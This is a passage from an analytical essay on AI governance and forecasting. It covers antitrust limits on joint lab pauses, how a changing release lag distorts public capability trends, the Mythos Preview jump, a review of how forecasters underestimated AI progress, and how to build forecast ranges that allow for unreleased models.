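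Sharing information makes the legal problem harder. Competitors who exchange production plans can more easily keep prices high or quality low, which is why antitrust lawyers tell companies not to exchange them. For a lab, those plans include training schedules and release dates, and a joint pause would depend on that information. Giving it to an independent evaluator who reports only whether each lab has complied would reduce the risk that the labs use it for other purposes, but it would not make an illegal agreement legal.

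Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. In October, the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or trying to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse.

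The labs may not need an antitrust exemption for everything they want to do. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) includes a November discussion of whether such cooperation fits within existing law or requires clearer guidance from regulators. Shared testing methods and warnings about security flaws are probably much easier to defend than a common limit on capabilities. Congress could avoid most of the problem by setting the limit itself, since each lab would then be following a law rather than an agreement with its competitors.

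## Forecasting abilities that have not been disclosed

Anyone who wants to set a limit on AI capabilities needs some idea of when models will reach it. These forecasts often fail to separate three questions: what exists inside the labs now, what will exist there by a certain date, and what the public will be able to use by then.

A forecast can be right about what a lab has built but wrong about what it will release, or the reverse. Suppose someone predicted in early September 2026 that by the end of October OpenAI would have a model much better than GPT-6 Astra at unsupervised work, and that customers would be using it. OpenAI built such a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but cancelled its release. Another forecaster might have assumed that GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best model and predicted a better public one for November. That prediction came true with GPT-6.2 Astra, but the assumption was false because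 OpenAI already had the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

Which question matters depends on who is asking. A hospital planning to buy software needs to know what will be on sale, while an official worried that spies will steal a model needs to know what labs have already built.

### How a changing release lag distorts a trend

Most published trends use public models and their release dates. Suppose the best model inside the labs improves by $r$ points a year, and the public gets each model after a lag of $L$ years. If the lag changes by $\Delta L$ over one year, the best public score rises in that year by

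$$r\,(1-\Delta L).$$

Suppose true progress is 14 points a year and the lag grows from two months to six over a year. The best public model is two months old at the start of the year and six months old at the end, so the second model is only eight months newer than the first. Public scores therefore rise by 14 × 8/12, or about 9.3 points, and an observer would see progress slow by a third even though the labs had not slowed. If the lag instead shrank from six months to two, the public would get 16 months of progress in 12, and scores would rise by about 18.7 points, which would look like an acceleration.

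The error from a growing lag can last longer than the error from a shrinking one. A lag can't fall below zero, so labs that start with a six-month lag can add at most 7 points to public scores by releasing sooner. After that, scores go back to rising 14 points a year. But a lag can keep growing for as long as companies hold back more, and if it grew by 12 months in a year, public scores would not change that year.

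A trend fitted to public models measures how fast labs release better models. It matches the pace of research only while the lag between developing a model and releasing it is steady. Past changes in that lag add to the scatter around the trend line, so a good error range partly covers them, but it doesn't cover a new policy of keeping the best models internal. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic by using internal dates, which few other outsiders can get.

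### The acceleration of 2024

A shrinking lag probably does not explain the best-known change in the public trend. Epoch AI found that the top ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The METR time horizon sped up too, by 40% in October 2024, which Epoch AI considers consistent with the change in the index. (The rates of 6 and 14 points come from a later analysis, which fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models and left out the very uncertain scores from before 2023.)

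Released models that improve by 15 points a year instead of 8 gain an extra 14 points over two years. If the labs' internal progress had stayed at 8 points a year, the delay before release would have had to shrink by 21 months to produce that gain. OpenAI held GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and eliminating a delay of that length would explain only 4 of the 14 points.

Epoch AI fitted several curves to the data, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to find out what kind of acceleration this was, and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Two separate straight lines did best on the three measures that showed a speedup. So progress seems to have shifted to a faster but steady pace, and a forecaster in 2025 mainly had to decide whether that pace would last.

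### The jump to Mythos Preview

The same question arose with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic's staff had been using it since February 24, but outsiders knew little about it until a leak in late March. The newsletter Forecasting AI Futures had recently speculated about how fast AI would progress, and its author admitted having "completely failed to anticipate this".

Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161, as read from Anthropic's chart of AECI scores. Anthropic announced the two models 61 days apart. At the earlier pace of 15.7 points a year, the score would have risen by 2.6 points in that time, so Mythos Preview was more than 5 points above the old trend, or about four months ahead of it.

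Anthropic also estimated how much steeper the trend had become, and the result depended on where it placed the bend in the trend line. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The larger estimate depends on very few models and on the date Anthropic chose for its announcement. If the company had first revealed the model on June 9, when it released Fable 5, the same 8 points would have been spread over four months instead of two, and the apparent rate would have halved.

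The choice of date also affects how unusual the model looks on the public index. Epoch AI gives Fable 5 an ECI score of 162.5, half a point above a trend line that Epoch fitted partly to Fable 5. On the AECI, Mythos Preview scored 2.4 points lower than Fable 5's twin. If the difference was similar on the ECI, Mythos Preview would have scored about 160. That would be about 2 points above the trend on the day staff began using it, but only about half a point above on the day of the announcement.

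Analysts disagreed about the cause. Anthropic credited human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped significantly, but it kept the details secret. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had trained the model with about $10^{27}$ operations. Forecasting AI Futures pointed out that this roughly matched the industry's long-term trend in computing. If Anthropic's earlier models had been below that trend, the jump might be a one-time gain. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

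Forecasting AI Futures also described Mythos Preview as probably an outlier, but worked out what would follow if it wasn't. It estimated the model's time horizon at 87 hours. If that doubled every month, models could do tasks of about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, more than five years of full-time work.

Later models ruled out the fastest scenario. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, although it was in a smaller class of model and there had been little time to use Mythos in developing it. A better test is the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The best models reached three hours in April, so doubling every month would have brought them to six hours in May. In October, Todd still considered six hours a reasonable forecast for the end of the year.

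But the more cautious estimate, which Anthropic calculated in April with the earlier bend, almost exactly matched METR's factor of 1.9 in November. The later models therefore confirmed a faster trend at Anthropic, though part of the gain may have been a one-time jump, as dprkay thinks, or the company may have been repeating OpenAI's 2024 speedup, as nostalgebraist suggests. The evidence for a faster trend across the whole industry is weaker.

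A forecaster who accepts METR's finding should expect faster improvement as well as a better starting point. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) came to think it much more likely that AI would soon fully automate AI research, because AI was already helping more than he had expected and was improving faster. He was less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Without enough computing power for experiments, more research labor might help less and less, and METR's public evidence doesn't rule that out.

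### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. The forecasts came from superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), the general public, AI experts, company leaders and Todd himself. Some of them were from LEAP, a recurring survey that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. LEAP's participants include superforecasters, AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

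| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, more than most expected | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most: 4% | 5.7% |
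| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. He thinks someone who expected the leaders' predictions for the next six months to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

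The least accurate forecast was in mathematics. The 2054 estimate comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd gave a 7% chance that it would happen by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. When he did so in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

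Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. Nearly every row in the table depends on how fast AI improved, so the six overly pessimistic forecasts count for much less than six independent errors would. If progress had stalled in 2025, most of these forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

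Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old trend of 8 ECI points a year and the new one of 15. The midpoint, 11.5, is 7 points too low after two years, or about half a year of progress. He also underrated how quickly a low benchmark score can climb. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, like ARC-AGI, a model that gains 14 ECI points a year would score 0.3%, 5%, 50% and 95% in successive years. Someone who saw only the first two scores and drew a straight line would predict about 10% for the third.

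The table also mixes questions about public models with questions about hidden ones. The benchmark scores mostly concern models that outsiders could test. The Millennium forecast covered any model, released or not, and an unreleased one settled it. If the question had been whether a public model could solve such a problem by September 2026, nobody could have answered confidently, because OpenAI never reported testing GPT-6 Astra on one.

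### How much insiders gain from seeing hidden models

Company leaders know their own unreleased models, which must help. But the advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead. Suppose an outsider wrongly believes that the best public model is the best in existence, when a hidden one is 3.5 points better. The outsider also expects 8 points of progress a year, while the true figure is 15. The error after $T$ years is

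$$3.5+7T.$$

The hidden model accounts for half of the 7-point error after six months, but only a fifth of the 17.5-point error after two years. Most of Todd's forecasts were for more than a year ahead, so not knowing about hidden models was probably a minor cause of the errors, and it certainly can't explain why researchers were 28 years off about mathematics.

Some outsiders also did about as well as the leaders. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by people then working outside the labs, is one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at. He reports that events have since moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. His own forecasts improved by the end of 2025 after he corrected his two mistakes, and neither correction required inside information.

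Leaders also know how much computing power they have ordered and which experiments looked promising, and they can make some of their predictions come true by assigning more people to a project. They may also have been biased in a direction that turned out to be right. A person who starts an AI company probably already believes in rapid progress, and optimism helps in raising money. When progress is fast, that attitude would produce good forecasts even without special knowledge. Todd's test for leaders was also lenient, because a window of six to 18 months is easy to hit.

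Subject expertise alone doesn't seem to be enough to make forecasts more accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and subject specialists were almost equally accurate on short-term questions in a large tournament that began in 2022. The tournament's best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. The tournament covered many subjects besides AI, so this result doesn't contradict Todd's finding that AI experts did better on AI.

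LEAP could help separate these explanations, because industry leaders and outsiders answer the same questions. If leaders do better mainly because they see unreleased models, their advantage should be largest on questions that resolve within a few months. If it is just as large on questions that resolve after two years, it is more likely that they have better theories, or that they were just more optimistic in a period when optimistic forecasts turned out to be right.

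### What a score leaves out

Even someone who could forecast a score perfectly would not know which abilities come with it. For example, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a pretraining loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the overfeed.news summary of his essay doesn't list any.

Forecasting is difficult partly because long tasks can suddenly become possible after a small average improvement. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time completes the proof in 0.2% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in 13% of attempts, and at 99.5%, in 37%. If each step were a single token, going from 97% to 99% would lower the loss on those tokens by only 0.02. For most valuable work, nobody knows what a forecaster would need to know to predict the change from the loss: how many steps the task has, which steps the model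 tends to get wrong, and whether it can notice and fix its mistakes.

Todd, for example, expected a larger gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new insights. The gap turned out to be small. But people who expected high scores to transform the economy quickly would have overestimated what the scores implied.

Pachocki's expectation can't be scored, because people could disagree about whether almost any new ability is transformative. He could make it testable by naming some tasks and giving each a probability. For example, he might say that the first model with a loss below 0.70 has a 60% chance of completing a certain kind of laboratory project without help. He would also have to say whether he meant an internal OpenAI model or a released one, and how much post-training it would have had.

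### How to state a range

Epoch AI's projection of the public ECI is a good starting point. Epoch refitted the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and added the usual scatter of models around the line. The central estimate for December 31, 2026, is 169.9, with a 90% range from 166.2 to 176.3. The range extends further above the central estimate than below it, which seems right after so many underestimates. But the projection is for the next record-setting public model and doesn't account for hidden ones.

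A forecaster in December 2026 could add that allowance in steps. The best public score is 174, give or take about 3 points, judging by Epoch AI's range for Fable 5. Anthropic has disclosed two gaps, 1.5 points in summer and 6.9 in November, so the best hidden model might be 1.5 to 7 points ahead. These gaps are on Anthropic's scale, and other labs' may be larger. Progress over the next six months might run at 14 to 28 points a year. For the public forecast, the release lag next June might be two to six months.

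If these errors are independent, the forecaster can combine them by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. For the best hidden model today, for instance, the error is $\sqrt{3^2+2.75^2}\approx 4$ points. This gives:

| Question | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model inside any lab, December 2026 | 178 | 174 to 182 |
| Best model inside any lab, June 2027 | 189 | 183 to 194 |
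| Best public model, June 2027 | 182 | 175 to 188 |

The inputs are rough guesses, and another forecaster might reasonably choose wider ranges. Adding six months of progress at 14 points a year to today's public score gives 181, almost the same as the central estimate for the best public model. Hidden models therefore mostly add uncertainty to a forecast of the best public model, but ignoring them would make a forecast of the best model that will exist, released or not, 8 points too low.

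A single forecast range does not represent a possible change of policy well, so a forecaster who thinks there is a 15% chance that the labs will stop releasing stronger models should state that chance separately. If they did stop, the best public score would stay near 174 while the scores of unreleased models continued to rise.

The forecaster should also record which version of the index the forecast uses, since Epoch AI refits it, and decide in advance what evidence will settle each question. Public scores appear within days of a release, but hidden scores take much longer to come out. Anthropic had a model better than Fable 5.2 in September, but a forecaster who had guessed this could not have confirmed it until December.
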